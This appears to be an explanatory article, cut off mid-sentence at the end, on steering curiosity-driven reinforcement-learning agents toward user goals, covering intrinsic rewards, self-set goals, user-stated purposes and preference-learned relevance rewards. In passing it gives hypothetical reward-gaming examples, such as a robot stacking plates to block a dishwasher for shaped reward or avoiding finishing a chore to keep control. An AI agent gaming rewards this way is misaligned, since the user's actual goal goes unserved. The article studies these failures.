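# Steering curiosity-driven agents toward user goals without destroying their exploration

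## Curiosity signals and why they miss what users want

A curiosity-driven agent is a computer program that learns by acting and rewards itself for experiences such as reaching a place it has rarely visited, encountering an event it failed to predict or improving a skill. Such agents control robots, play video games, search through simulator settings and write practice problems for language models. Because the agent computes this reward from its own experience, nobody has to tell it what to try next. But the reward has no built-in connection to anyone's needs, so the agent can learn for a very long time without learning much that its user can use. Steering means biasing the exploration toward what the user cares about by changing the rewards, the agent's choice of goals or the constraints it works under. It is hard to do this without stopping the exploration.

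### Two rewards in one sum

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, s, and picks an action, a. The environment moves to a next state, s′, and returns a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where the return for an open-ended task is

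G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. The agent has to gather its own data, and this creates the exploration-exploitation trade-off. If it sticks to what already works, most of the environment stays unknown. If it looks around, it gives up reward it could have had now.

Curiosity enters as a second reward, added to the first:

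r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

The task reward, r_task (usually called the extrinsic reward in papers), measures success at what the user asked for. The agent computes the intrinsic reward, r_intrinsic, from its own experience, and β sets its weight. Researchers have no agreed way to choose β. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave the task reward a weight of 1.0 and curiosity a weight of 0.01, did no tuning, and left the best combination to future work. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the weight to shrink over time, because a bonus that never fades can bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task.

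### The kitchen robot

A hypothetical household robot has one arm and a camera. Its kitchen contains a dishwasher, a drawer with forty loose pieces of cutlery, and a television showing static. A remote control on the counter switches the television to a random channel. The user wants the dishes cleared, meaning off the table and in the dishwasher with the door shut. The task reward is 1 when that happens and 0 at every other moment.

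To clear dishes, a robot has to pull down the dishwasher door, slide out the rack, grip a plate by its edge, set it in a slot, and so on. A robot that moves its arm at random will almost never complete this long sequence. In its early weeks, the task reward is therefore almost always zero, and the robot's behavior depends only on the intrinsic reward.

### Five signals and what they do in the kitchen

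**Count-based novelty** pays the agent for states it has seldom visited:

r_intrinsic = N(s)^(−1/2)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. A first visit earns 1 and a hundredth earns 0.1. With a camera this breaks down, since no two images are quite alike and nearly every count stays at zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got around the problem with a density model, which assigns each image a probability. If one more viewing raises that probability a lot, the image was unfamiliar, and the method gives it a low "pseudo-count". Their agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

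In the kitchen, the same bonus rewards less useful outcomes. Each frame of static gets a bonus because the camera has never recorded that exact pattern, unless the density model treats all static as alike. Each new arrangement of forks gets one too. A loaded dishwasher is also new at first, but by the hundredth load its bonus has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

**Prediction error** pays for surprise. The agent trains a forward model f, which predicts the features φ of the next observation, and collects the squared error:

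r_intrinsic = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

Rewarding prediction error works well for a cupboard door: the robot swings it, the model learns how it swings, and the reward fades. But television static never becomes predictable, so the reward for watching it never fades. Researchers call getting stuck on unlearnable randomness like this the noisy-TV problem. It arises because prediction error mixes epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove, with aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't. Burda and colleagues tested the problem by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although agents that trained for long enough sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

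**Ensemble disagreement** tries to pay for the epistemic part only. The agent trains several forward models on different samples of its experience and uses the spread of their predictions as the reward:

r_intrinsic = average over i of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where f̄ is the mean prediction. Where the agent has little data, the models make different guesses. Where it has plenty, they agree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, point out that this holds for random events too: after enough static, all the models predict the same average grey, and the television stops paying.

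The distraction of the cutlery drawer is harder to remove because its forty loose pieces, though not random, can lie in more arrangements than the robot will ever see. Pathak and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which a robot arm could keep playing with a bunch of keys and never try another object because the keys' movements are so hard to predict. They present this as a problem for curiosity signals based on prediction error or visit counts. An ensemble would also need a great deal of data before its members' predictions about the cutlery agreed, so for the user's purposes the robot may never stop rearranging it.

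**Learning progress** pays for the fall in error and ignores its level:

r_intrinsic = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

where eₙ is the prediction error before a new piece of experience and eₙ₊₁ the error after it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) presents it as the refinement that followed once plain prediction error had turned out to hold agents on noise. The kitchen robot leaves the television, because its error there never falls. It works on the cutlery for as long as its predictions improve, then moves on to the cupboard hinges or the way a sponge bounces. Dishes get their turn as one learnable thing among many, and plenty of learnable things are of no interest to anybody.

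In practice, the protection against noise is also weaker than the formula implies. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested a closely related signal, information gain, which rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its model of the world. In grid worlds with randomly moving walls, an agent that had to learn its own representation of the scene fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal. Remedies for noise exist, but they have drawbacks.

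**Empowerment** pays for control. It is the largest mutual information, over all ways of choosing actions, between the agent's action A and the state that follows:

r_intrinsic = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so empowerment is high where different actions lead reliably to different results. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that, without noise, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. A position from which the robot can produce eight different results scores 3 bits, and one with two results scores 1 bit.

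An empowerment-driven robot therefore stays near whatever it can control. It stands at the counter with everything in reach. It has no reason to go exploring, and it has a reason to avoid finishing the chore: plates behind a shut door are plates it can no longer move in one step, so a cleared table scores lower than a full one. In the simpler of the two setups that Mantiuk and colleagues built, the empowerment agent stayed in its starting state for all 10,000 steps. Their other agent, which learned its own representation, explored the corner room where it began and never got out. The same drive did better in environments that kept changing at random, where holding on to control required moving about. (Whether to measure the robot's control or the user's is a separate choice, and an important one.)

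*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) rules out imperfect training as the cause of these failures by working out the exact best policies for several intrinsic rewards on one small invented machine. The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Playing keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with digits and random colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way, so playing teaches it nothing that it wouldn't learn by inspecting.

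Every policy that maximises the prediction-error or empowerment reward skips the inspection, as does every policy that maximises the count-based reward when scoring runs for 64 steps or more. A more powerful learner would only reach the display more reliably. Maximising information gain led to inspection here for every discount factor between 0 and 1, which is a good argument for preferring signals of that family.

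This still doesn't show that curiosity signals serve the user, because none of the five formulas has a term for what the user wants. If the robot had a different owner, who wanted the cutlery sorted and didn't care about dishes, it would compute the same intrinsic rewards.

### Agents that set their own goals

The signals so far attach a value to states, actions or predictions. Another design has the agent invent goals and practise them. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair,

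g = (z_g, R_g)

where z_g is a compact description of the goal, such as "blue plate in the lower rack", and R_g is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress toward it. The agent then learns a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), a single policy that takes the goal as an input next to the state. One trained network can thus attempt many different goals, depending on the description it receives.

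The agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, scores the result with R_g, updates its policy and picks again. In this setting, learning progress is the recent change in the agent's success at a goal, also called competence progress. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, used it to choose what a real humanoid robot practised. The robot can score a stored result against any goal, so failed attempts have some value. A robot that tries to push an object to the right and sends it left makes no progress on that goal but learns something about pushing the object left.

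An autotelic kitchen robot might practise "fork in the third compartment", "television on channel 7" and "plate in the rack". Only the last would matter much to its user. But a person can read and reweight a list of goals, which is hard to do with a squared error in a feature space.

### Two ways to fail

Exploration breadth is the share of reachable states, outcomes or skills that the agent has covered. It is different from goal relevance, which is how much the agent's exploration and learning serve the user's current or likely future goals.

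An unsteered agent can explore widely and never reach what the user needs. Video game experiments tend to obscure this problem. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, with no access to the score, the better of their two main variants outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games they tried. They suggest this is partly because designers lay out games so that players tend to find new sights and points together. Where new sights don't bring points, as in Atlantis, a curious agent can score lower than one that plays at random.

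Exploring out of curiosity may not prepare an agent for the chores a user wants done. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards, including versions of all five signals above, in several environments, one of which was a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. The arm explored for a million steps without pursuing any chore. The researchers then tested policies for particular chores that had been trained inside the agent's own model of the kitchen. One novelty signal led to a policy that opened the microwave every time, but only one of the 24 rewards led to any success with the bottom burner, at 20%, and none led to a policy that opened the hinged cabinet. The comparison is rough, and the researchers warn against reading a precise ranking into it.

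The opposite failure is steering so strongly that the agent stops discovering new things. Suppose the user, tired of the static, rewards the robot for every second its gripper spends near a plate. The robot will hover over the table and never try the dishwasher door, so it won't find out that the rack slides. In the extreme case, the agent gets no curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues tested that case in a maze of nine rooms whose only task reward was +1 at the far end. Agents with the task reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

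Keller and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting. After a phase of pure exploration, they trained task policies for varying lengths of time inside the agent's fixed model of the game. Policies trained for 50,000 updates instead of 5,000 did better at first but improved less once they returned to the real game. In the researchers' view, the model covered familiar situations well but the next stages poorly, so more training only tied the policy more closely to what the agent had already learned.

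Adjusting β does not solve this problem, because it scales useful and useless curiosity alike. If static yields an intrinsic reward of 1 per step and β = 0.01, a hundred steps in front of the television earn as much reward as clearing one table, ignoring discounting. Lowering β enough to make the television unattractive also reduces the appeal of the unexplored dishwasher door in the same proportion.

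### Why exploration is worth keeping

Despite these problems, curiosity is still useful when the reward is rare and the route to it unknown, as in the maze, because the agent needs a reason to explore rooms that give no reward. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argues that curiosity serves this purpose in living organisms as well, and that it also helps when rewards are deceptive and lead a learner away from the solution. For example, if the user rewarded the robot for each plate it brought closer to the dishwasher, it could collect a lot of reward by stacking plates on the floor in front of the machine, where they would stop the door from opening.

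Users' goals also change. A robot that clears dishes this month may have to set the table next month, and earlier exploration can shorten the new training. In Craftax, Keller and colleagues let agents explore for 5 million steps and then practise the task for 500,000. The best of them scored 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch with the same amount of practice. The agent that started from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. That comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration, so for a single fixed task, exploring took more steps than it saved. Exploring first is worthwhile when several tasks can benefit from it, or when the agent has time to spare beforehand and the user's time is scarce.

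The hardest benefit to foresee comes from stepping stones, skills that look irrelevant until a later skill depends on them. Forestier and colleagues let their humanoid robot explore many kinds of goals involving objects on a table, some of which could serve as tools for moving others. Practising the whole range could teach it complex skills, such as using one tool to work another, more efficiently than practising those skills alone. The engineers had defined the goal spaces beforehand, which kept the robot's exploration within sensible limits that a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have. Still, the result makes it harder to judge quickly whether a robot is wasting its time in the cutlery drawer. A robot that has spent a week on forks may have learned to grip thin, slippery objects by the edge, a skill it will need for plates.

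## Stating what the user wants the agent to explore

The curiosity formulas have no term for what the user wants, so steering starts by adding one. The kitchen robot's owner may ask for "help with the dishes". A human helper would understand that this includes the wine glasses and that, in a holiday flat without a dishwasher, it means washing up by hand. The robot needs a version of the request that it can check against what its camera records. Because the owner can't foresee every chore, the request also has to cover a range of outcomes worth exploring.

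### From a purpose to a state of the kitchen

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, break this translation into stages. They study autotelic robots that build up skills before anyone assigns them a task. A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, stated without reference to any particular place. In one of their examples, the purpose is to have fruit sorted into containers. That might mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one home, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. They call each setting, including the robot's own body, a domain. The goals are the concrete outcomes that satisfy the purpose in that domain.

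The robot works from an internal copy of the purpose. The latest version of the framework, from December 2025, calls a copy that the robot learns from its user a "mission" and one that the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged, a "need". Earlier versions call both "desires". *Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, 2025) describes a purpose as whatever people want a robot "to learn, do, or avoid", so a purpose can also be to avoid something.

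The owner and the robot don't perceive the kitchen in the same way, and the framework's definition of alignment allows for this. Let h(s) be the owner's description of a state s of the kitchen, and r(s) the robot's description of the same state. Each purpose is a set P of acceptable descriptions. The states that satisfy it are then

G_human = { s : h(s) ∈ P_human }

G_robot = { s : r(s) ∈ P_robot }

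and the two are aligned when G_human and G_robot are the same set. The robot's inner representation can be as alien as it likes, provided it picks out the same states. Suppose the dishwasher door looks shut on camera but the latch hasn't caught. That state is in the robot's set and not in the owner's, so the two are misaligned, even if they agree on every other arrangement of the kitchen.

This definition is practical because an owner can check it by looking at particular states and saying yes or no to each. But a set of end states leaves out how the robot got there, unless the descriptions include it. For example, a robot that slams every drawer at midnight may end up at the same clear table as a quiet one.

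### Where the translation can fail

Baldassarre and Duro's group divides the problem into four parts: aligning the robot's purposes with those of humans, arbitrating between competing purposes, grounding an abstract purpose in a particular domain, and acquiring the competence to carry it out.

They describe three routes to alignment. A designer can hardwire the purpose, which works only if the designer has captured it correctly. A user can state it in a shared medium, most obviously language, but words are ambiguous and the robot may need a lot of correction. Or the robot can infer the purpose from examples of outcomes the user approves of, but then the user has to supply the examples and the robot has to generalise from a handful of them.

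They also separate two things a user might mean, and the difference matters a great deal for exploration. If the owner just wants the table cleared, one acceptable outcome that the robot can reliably reach is enough. If the owner wants a robot that is ready for any request of a certain kind, it should be able to reach every acceptable outcome, or as many as possible. The measure of success is then an average,

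J = average of C(s) over all states s in G

where C(s), between 0 and 1, is the robot's competence at producing state s, for instance its chance of doing so within a trial. A robot that always manages the lower rack and never the upper one passes the first test. On the second it scores 0.5, if each rack accounts for half of the acceptable outcomes. The second case is the one that calls for curiosity, because the robot has to find out what the acceptable outcomes are and practise all of them.

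Grounding is working out what the purpose means in this kitchen. The robot has to recognise the objects in front of it, decide which ones the purpose involves, and generate candidate end states. Competence is learning to reach those states. The simplest reward is 1 inside the goal set and 0 outside, but the robot rarely receives such a reward, which is the problem that made curiosity necessary in the first place.

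Arbitration has the most worked-out example. When a robot can serve several purposes at once, the framework adds them up:

U = π₁u₁ + π₂u₂ + …

where uᵢ is how well the current situation satisfies purpose i, and πᵢ is that purpose's priority. In one scenario, a robot has a need to recharge, with priority 2, and a mission to visit a person during the day, to which the user gives priority 10. The robot keeps visiting and risks running flat. At night the mission has no weight, but on one trip the robot disturbs someone who is asleep. The user lowers the mission's priority to 5 and attaches a negative utility to approaching people at night. After that the robot recharges when it is low and leaves sleepers alone.

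Baldassarre and Duro's group recommend using priorities rather than utilities to balance one purpose against another, since changing the utilities would distort the ranking of outcomes within a purpose. The night-time rule belongs in the utilities, though, because it changes what counts as a good visit. Priorities are hard to choose if the owner doesn't know the scale on which the robot scores a low battery. If visits have a priority of 10 and charging has 2, charging outweighs a visit only when its utility is more than five times as high. If the priority of visits is lowered to 5, charging's utility must be more than two and a half times as high. Without knowing the scale, the owner can only set these numbers by trial and error.

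The scenarios in this framework are hypothetical. The theory includes proofs of the conditions under which alignment holds, and it helps identify the source of a mistake. For example, a robot that sorts plastic fruit has a grounding problem, while one that drops real fruit lacks competence. The theory isn't evidence that a robot built this way would behave well.

### A region of interest that the user can move

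Grounding is much easier when the user can state the wish as a measurement. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla, 2025) presents a search method for that situation, intended for artists and scientists looking for patterns in complex systems. These are simulations in which large structures emerge from local interactions among many simple parts. The user marks out a region of interest with an explicit constraint, for example that dark areas should cover between 30% and 40% of the image. The program tries to find as many different patterns as it can inside that region (constrained diversity) while maintaining the variety of everything it has found (global diversity).

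They tested it on two systems. Gray-Scott reaction-diffusion simulates two chemicals that spread across a grid and react with each other. The search controls two parameters, the rates at which one chemical enters and the other leaves. Most settings produce nothing of interest, since 90.8% of random ones end in a uniform image. Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update their values according to their neighbours. This version has 41 parameters, and only 19.0% of random settings end in a uniform image.

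The algorithm belongs to the same family as the one that Forestier and colleagues used on their humanoid robot. For every run it stores the parameters, the final image, a summary of the image in ten numbers (its brightness, the share of it that is filled, and several descriptors of shape), and a label. The label is +1 for an inlier, a result that meets the user's constraint, and −1 for an outlier. After 250 runs with random parameters, the program repeats four steps:

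1. It draws a goal at random from the box that encloses all the summaries found so far.
2. With probability 0.5, it admits every stored result as a possible starting point. Otherwise it admits inliers only.
3. Among the admitted results, it finds the one closest to the goal. It compares only three of the ten numbers, picked at random each time, because a search on all ten tends to favour neighbours that differ along just a few of them.
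4. It adds random noise to that result's parameters, runs the simulation, and stores the outcome with its label.

The constraint affects only the labels and, through them, the second step, so the user can easily change it during the search. Suppose a user who asked for images with 60% to 70% of the area filled decides that 30% to 40% looks more promising. The program checks each stored image against the new range and rewrites the labels. It has no network to retrain and no need to restart, and images that were useless to the user before may now be the best starting points available. This works only if the earlier search kept some variety outside the old range, which is the main argument for using half of the draws on everything, not just the range the user asked for.

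Morel and colleagues tested four methods against the constraint that 60% to 70% of the image should be filled. One picked parameters at random. Two used the goal-based search without applying the constraint, comparing either all ten summary numbers or three random ones. The fourth added the 0.5 rule.

| Method | Gray-Scott: share of results in the region | Gray-Scott: seconds per inlier | Lenia: share of results in the region | Lenia: seconds per inlier |
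|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.68% | 22.8 | 8.33% | 9.2 |
| Goal search, all ten numbers | 5.35% | 6.6 | 11.7% | 6.8 |
| Goal search, three random numbers | 5.6% | 6.9 | 10.99% | 7.5 |
| Three random numbers and the 0.5 rule | 13.66% | 3.0 | 19.46% | 4.3 |

A high share of inliers could come from finding the same pattern many times, so the researchers also measured diversity. They divided a space of texture measurements into small bins and counted how many contained at least one result. On average over 50 runs on each system, the method with the 0.5 rule filled the most bins inside the user's region. Its global diversity was very close to that of the same search without the rule.

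When Morel and colleagues drew only from inliers, constrained diversity was high and global diversity fell. Ignoring the labels had the opposite effect. They call a setting of 0.5 a safe compromise and expect the best value to depend on the system and the region. A user has reason to raise it when certain about the region and to lower it when still looking around.

The test was also fairly easy because the constraint concerned the filled share of the image, which was already one of the ten numbers guiding the search. A property not among those numbers might be harder to pursue. The region stayed fixed during the measured runs, so they don't show how quickly the search recovers after a user moves it. If the region is rare, a search may also start with no examples of it. At a rate of 0.68%, the 250 random runs on Gray-Scott contain fewer than two inliers on average, and nearly one search in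 five would begin with none. The constraint can't guide those searches until a general draw lands in the region.

### Rating groups of patterns

Explicit constraints require the user to name the property that matters. Many users can recognise an interesting pattern but can't define it, and an older system, IMGEP-HOLMES, was designed for them. In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) first showed why a program can't just look for variety. They ran the same kind of search on Lenia with five different ways of summarising a pattern. Each search found patterns that varied greatly by its own summary but little by the others. One summary, meant to capture texture in general, led to vertical stripes at every possible spacing. In *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?*,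 Etcheverry, Chan and colleagues (2023) conclude that complex systems have no single true measure of interesting diversity.

IMGEP-HOLMES learns several ways to summarize patterns during its search. It starts with one neural network that compresses each pattern into a short code and reconstructs the pattern from it. When the reconstructions stop improving, the program sorts the patterns into two groups and trains a new network for each, and those groups can split again later. After every split, the search pauses while the user looks at a few examples from each current group and scores the group. The program then sets more of its goals in the groups with high scores.

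The experiment allowed for 11 splits in a search of 5,000 runs. A classifier simulated the user by counting the patterns of the preferred kind in each group and turning the count into a score. One simulated user preferred compact, self-contained patterns that resemble small animals, and the other preferred stripes and spirals that spread over the whole grid. Each search needed 11 interventions of about 6 scores, or roughly 66 clicks. With this guidance, the system found more diverse patterns in the preferred category than it did without guidance.

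That is very little feedback for a search of this size. But the simulated user was perfectly consistent and scored each group by counting its contents, whereas a person would glance at a few images and might change their mind halfway through. The program also never moves the boundary between two groups after drawing it, so a user whose interest cuts across the groups can't express it with any combination of scores. Etcheverry's team acknowledge that the structure is rigid. Morel and colleagues add that updating the hierarchy takes a lot of computation, which makes it hard to redirect the search quickly. Their own method has the opposite weakness, because a user can't describe a quality like "looks alive" as a range of pixel values.

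### Choosing how to ask

The best way to state what the user wants depends mostly on what the user can supply. A constraint requires the most knowledge at the start, because the user has to pick a property that the program can measure and a range that the system can reach. But the user then knows exactly what the program will count as a success and can change it at any time. For a kitchen robot, "plates upright in the rack" could be a constraint, but "a tidy kitchen" could be one only if somebody first worked out how to measure tidiness.

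Users who give ratings have to recognize what they want when they see it, and they need the patience to be available whenever the program needs a rating. The groups it shows them also have to match distinctions they care about. Ratings work better for images than for robots, since a person can judge a page of pictures in seconds but needs much longer to watch a page of video clips.

Comparisons make each judgement easier still. The user picks the better of two outcomes, and a learned reward model can turn many such choices into a reward for the agent. This suits qualities that come in degrees, such as how carefully a robot handles a glass. The user may have to make many choices, and the model still has to generalise correctly to outcomes that nobody compared. Morel and colleagues suggest a simpler, related method for regions that are hard to define. The user labels a few results as inside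 or outside the region, and the program infers the boundary.

A written or spoken description takes the least effort but leaves the most room for misunderstanding. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested this approach with a simulated robot arm on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. The user gave a purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". An object detector listed what was on the table, and a language model picked the relevant items. The arm then started exploring near a relevant object. Its reward gave equal weight to ensemble disagreement, a bonus for bringing the gripper within 15 cm of the object, and a bonus for lifting the object at least 5 cm.

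After exploring, the robot had to reach, push, or pick and place cubes to match target images. With the blue purpose, it did better on blue-cube tasks than it did under two comparison methods that explored without a purpose. It also learned to put the cube into a box, which it had not begun to learn under either of the other methods. It did somewhat worse on tasks unrelated to its purpose. The gains in pushing and placing are more interesting than the other results because no bonus directly rewarded those skills.

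This result is still weak evidence for steering by description. Cartoni and colleagues trained the purpose-directed robot only three times per condition. Matching "blue objects" to the blue cube is also about as easy as interpretation gets. The user's sentence determined only which object mattered, and the researchers had decided to encourage approaching and lifting. An owner who asked for "help with the dishes" would rely on the language model for much more, and would need some way to see which objects it had chosen. A sensible approach is to start with a description, have the program show its list of objects or a few sample outcomes, and add constraints where the user and the program disagree.

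### Wishes and prohibitions

All of these are ways for the user to express wishes, which tell the agent which outcomes are worth exploring. If the agent strays from them for a while, it loses time. A prohibition covers what the agent must not do even once, including while it practises. Baldassarre and Duro's group give the examples of a robot searching a personal bag, breaking fragile objects or entering a forbidden room.

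Their framework can express a prohibition as a purpose with negative utility. But in a weighted sum, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh any fixed penalty. Curiosity can supply that gain, because a shattering glass is new and surprising, and its fragments are unpredictable. The framework therefore also allows a strict order, in which the robot has to satisfy a safety purpose before it attends to anything else, and hardwired reflexes such as avoiding obstacles.

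A region of interest is no substitute for either. Under the 0.5 rule, half of the draws can start from any stored result, and 86% of the new Gray-Scott patterns still fell outside the region. This is harmless in a simulation and keeps the search flexible, but if the owner of a kitchen robot marked "unbroken glasses" as the region of interest, the robot would still regularly explore breaking them. The rule against breaking glasses has to be set separately, for instance as a limit on grip force that applies whatever goal the robot is practising.

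## Adding a relevance reward to the exploration reward

Once the kitchen robot's owner has stated a wish, the most direct way to use it is to pay the robot for it. The robot keeps its exploration reward and receives another for relevance:

r = α · r_relevance + r_exploration

The weight α sets the strength of the relevance reward. Unlike the task reward, a relevance reward can be given at every step, for instance whenever the robot grips a plate or pulls at the dishwasher door, so it can guide a robot that is still far from finishing the chore. It can also leave the robot hovering over the table, so it matters a lot how the agent combines the relevance and exploration rewards.

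### Learning a reward from comparisons

Comparisons yield only choices, while the agent needs a number at every step. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, use the standard way of turning such choices into a reward. The judge sees two short segments of behaviour, σ¹ and σ², and picks one. A neural network r̂ assigns a score to every state and action, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the scores into a predicted choice:

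P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(R¹) / (exp(R¹) + exp(R²))

where R¹ and R² are the sums of the scores over each segment. If R¹ is 2 and R² is 1, the model predicts that the judge will pick σ¹ with probability 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

L = −average of [ y₁ log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + y₂ log P(σ² ≻ σ¹) ]

where y₁ is 1 if the judge picked σ¹ and 0 otherwise, and y₂ is the reverse. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge did pick σ¹ and 1.31 if not, so wrong predictions change the network most.

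The formula depends only on the difference between R¹ and R², so adding 5 to every state's score doesn't change its predictions when the segments are the same length. Comparisons can therefore show that one state is better than another, but not that a state is worth more than zero. This matters a great deal when an agent can end its own episode.

### A trade-off that users can set afterwards

Human-aligned Skill Discovery, or HaSD, adds a reward of this kind to an agent that learns skills. A skill here is a policy with an extra input z, a short list of numbers, so that one network behaves differently for each z. The exploration reward comes from an earlier method, LSD:

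r_diversity = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The function φ places each state at a point in the same space as z. Training keeps two points no further apart than the states they stand for, so the agent can earn a lot only by really moving a long way in the direction that z specifies. Different directions then produce different skills. HaSD adds the learned reward:

r = α · r_human + r_diversity

α starts at 0 because an untrained agent's clips all show aimless movement, so the judge has nothing to compare. In the smaller experiment, α stayed at 0 for the first 30,000 of one million steps and at 0.2 for the rest.

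A good α is hard to choose in advance, and trying several would mean collecting new feedback for each. The extended version, α-HaSD, therefore makes α an input to the policy, π(a | s, z, α). During training, the program draws α at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Afterwards, the user can change α without retraining. The policy also handled values between the ones it had trained on, but not values outside their range.

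Hussonnois and colleagues first tested this in a round two-dimensional room with four hazardous areas. The agent started in the centre and had 75 steps. They compared it with four other methods:

- LSD, which has no information about preferences.
- DIAYN, which also has none, and only makes skills distinguishable from one another.
- SMERL, which maximises the reward first and then looks for different ways of earning it. One version received the true reward and another learned it from comparisons.
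- CDP, which uses preferences to choose the region where its goals may lie.

LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards. HaSD's skills covered the safe parts well and mostly avoided the hazards. Both versions of SMERL satisfied the preference slightly better but covered much less of the room. CDP chose safe goals but sometimes reached them by an unsafe route, because it evaluated only the destination. With α at 0, the adjustable version behaved like LSD, and as α rose, it stayed further from the hazards and covered less of the room.

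The researchers then trained a controller that combined the finished skills to reach random safe goals. It earned a reward only at the goal and received no information about hazards, so any caution had to come from the skills.

| Skills from | Goals reached | Mean safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL, learned reward | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL, true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
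| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

Adding the relevance reward to LSD lowered the share of goals reached by one percentage point and reduced the safety cost by about 44%. That is a good tradeoff if hazards are merely undesirable, but it would not be acceptable if they were prohibited, because more than half of the safety cost remained.

The goal in this test also suited the method. It was to travel as far as possible from the start while avoiding unsafe areas, so the relevance reward also favoured covering ground. The two rewards would conflict more if an owner cared only about the dishwasher. In an additional test, the researchers simulated a preference for the north-east of the room, and the skills stayed within that area.

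Results were less uniform in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots and rooms. In a room with hazards, HaSD again gave a better balance than LSD for two of the five robots, the simple point robot and a racing car. For the other three, an ordinary car, a dog-like robot and a four-legged "ant", LSD failed to learn useful skills. Its safety cost was low because the robots barely went anywhere, and HaSD had to rely mostly on the human reward. SMERL, tested here only on the point robot, was again safe but covered very little. In another room, where the simulated judge preferred behaviour that pushed a box far from its starting place, HaSD moved the box over more of the floor than LSD with every robot.

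A program supplied nearly all of this feedback by comparing segments according to a hidden true reward. When it supplied only 40 comparisons in the round room, HaSD satisfied the preference no better than LSD. To test human feedback, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons in about an hour by looking at drawings of the agent's path. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it in place of a person during training. The results were similar to those with the true reward, though noisier. The test shows that people can supply enough comparisons for a simple room, but it included only people who had designed the experiment.

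### Several kinds of relevant behaviour

Comparisons become inefficient when the user wants many different things. If a kitchen robot should learn to handle plates, glasses and pans, asking whether a well-placed plate is better than a well-placed glass yields little information. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) shows that the chance of a comparison being informative about a relevant kind of behaviour falls roughly in proportion to the number of kinds. In a round room divided into sectors, HaSD covered the wanted sectors noticeably less well once there were four of them.

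Their newer method, SRSD, asks the judge to label a clip instead, either as irrelevant or with the kind of behaviour it shows. A network learns to predict the labels, and the agent earns a reward for behaviour that the network assigns to a relevant kind. Each kind gets an equal share of the skills, since otherwise the agent could collect all its reward from the easiest kind. The weight of the relevance reward starts at 0 and grows with the share of the labelling budget already used, so the reward has little influence while the network has seen few examples.

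The researchers also tested this with human labels, which they again provided themselves. They gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for a room with four relevant sectors. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, yet the agent learned similar skills from both. Labels are the better choice when an owner can list the kinds of behaviour in advance, though comparisons still suit differences of degree within one kind.

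### Letting a model make the comparisons

An hour of human judgement is affordable, but a robot that learns from camera images may need a hundred thousand comparisons. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, gave this work to a language model. Their agent played NetHack, a dungeon game that describes many events in short text messages. Llama 2, an openly available language model, read pairs of messages and chose the better one or neither. For "neither", the training loss pulls the predicted probability towards one half. The agent then earned

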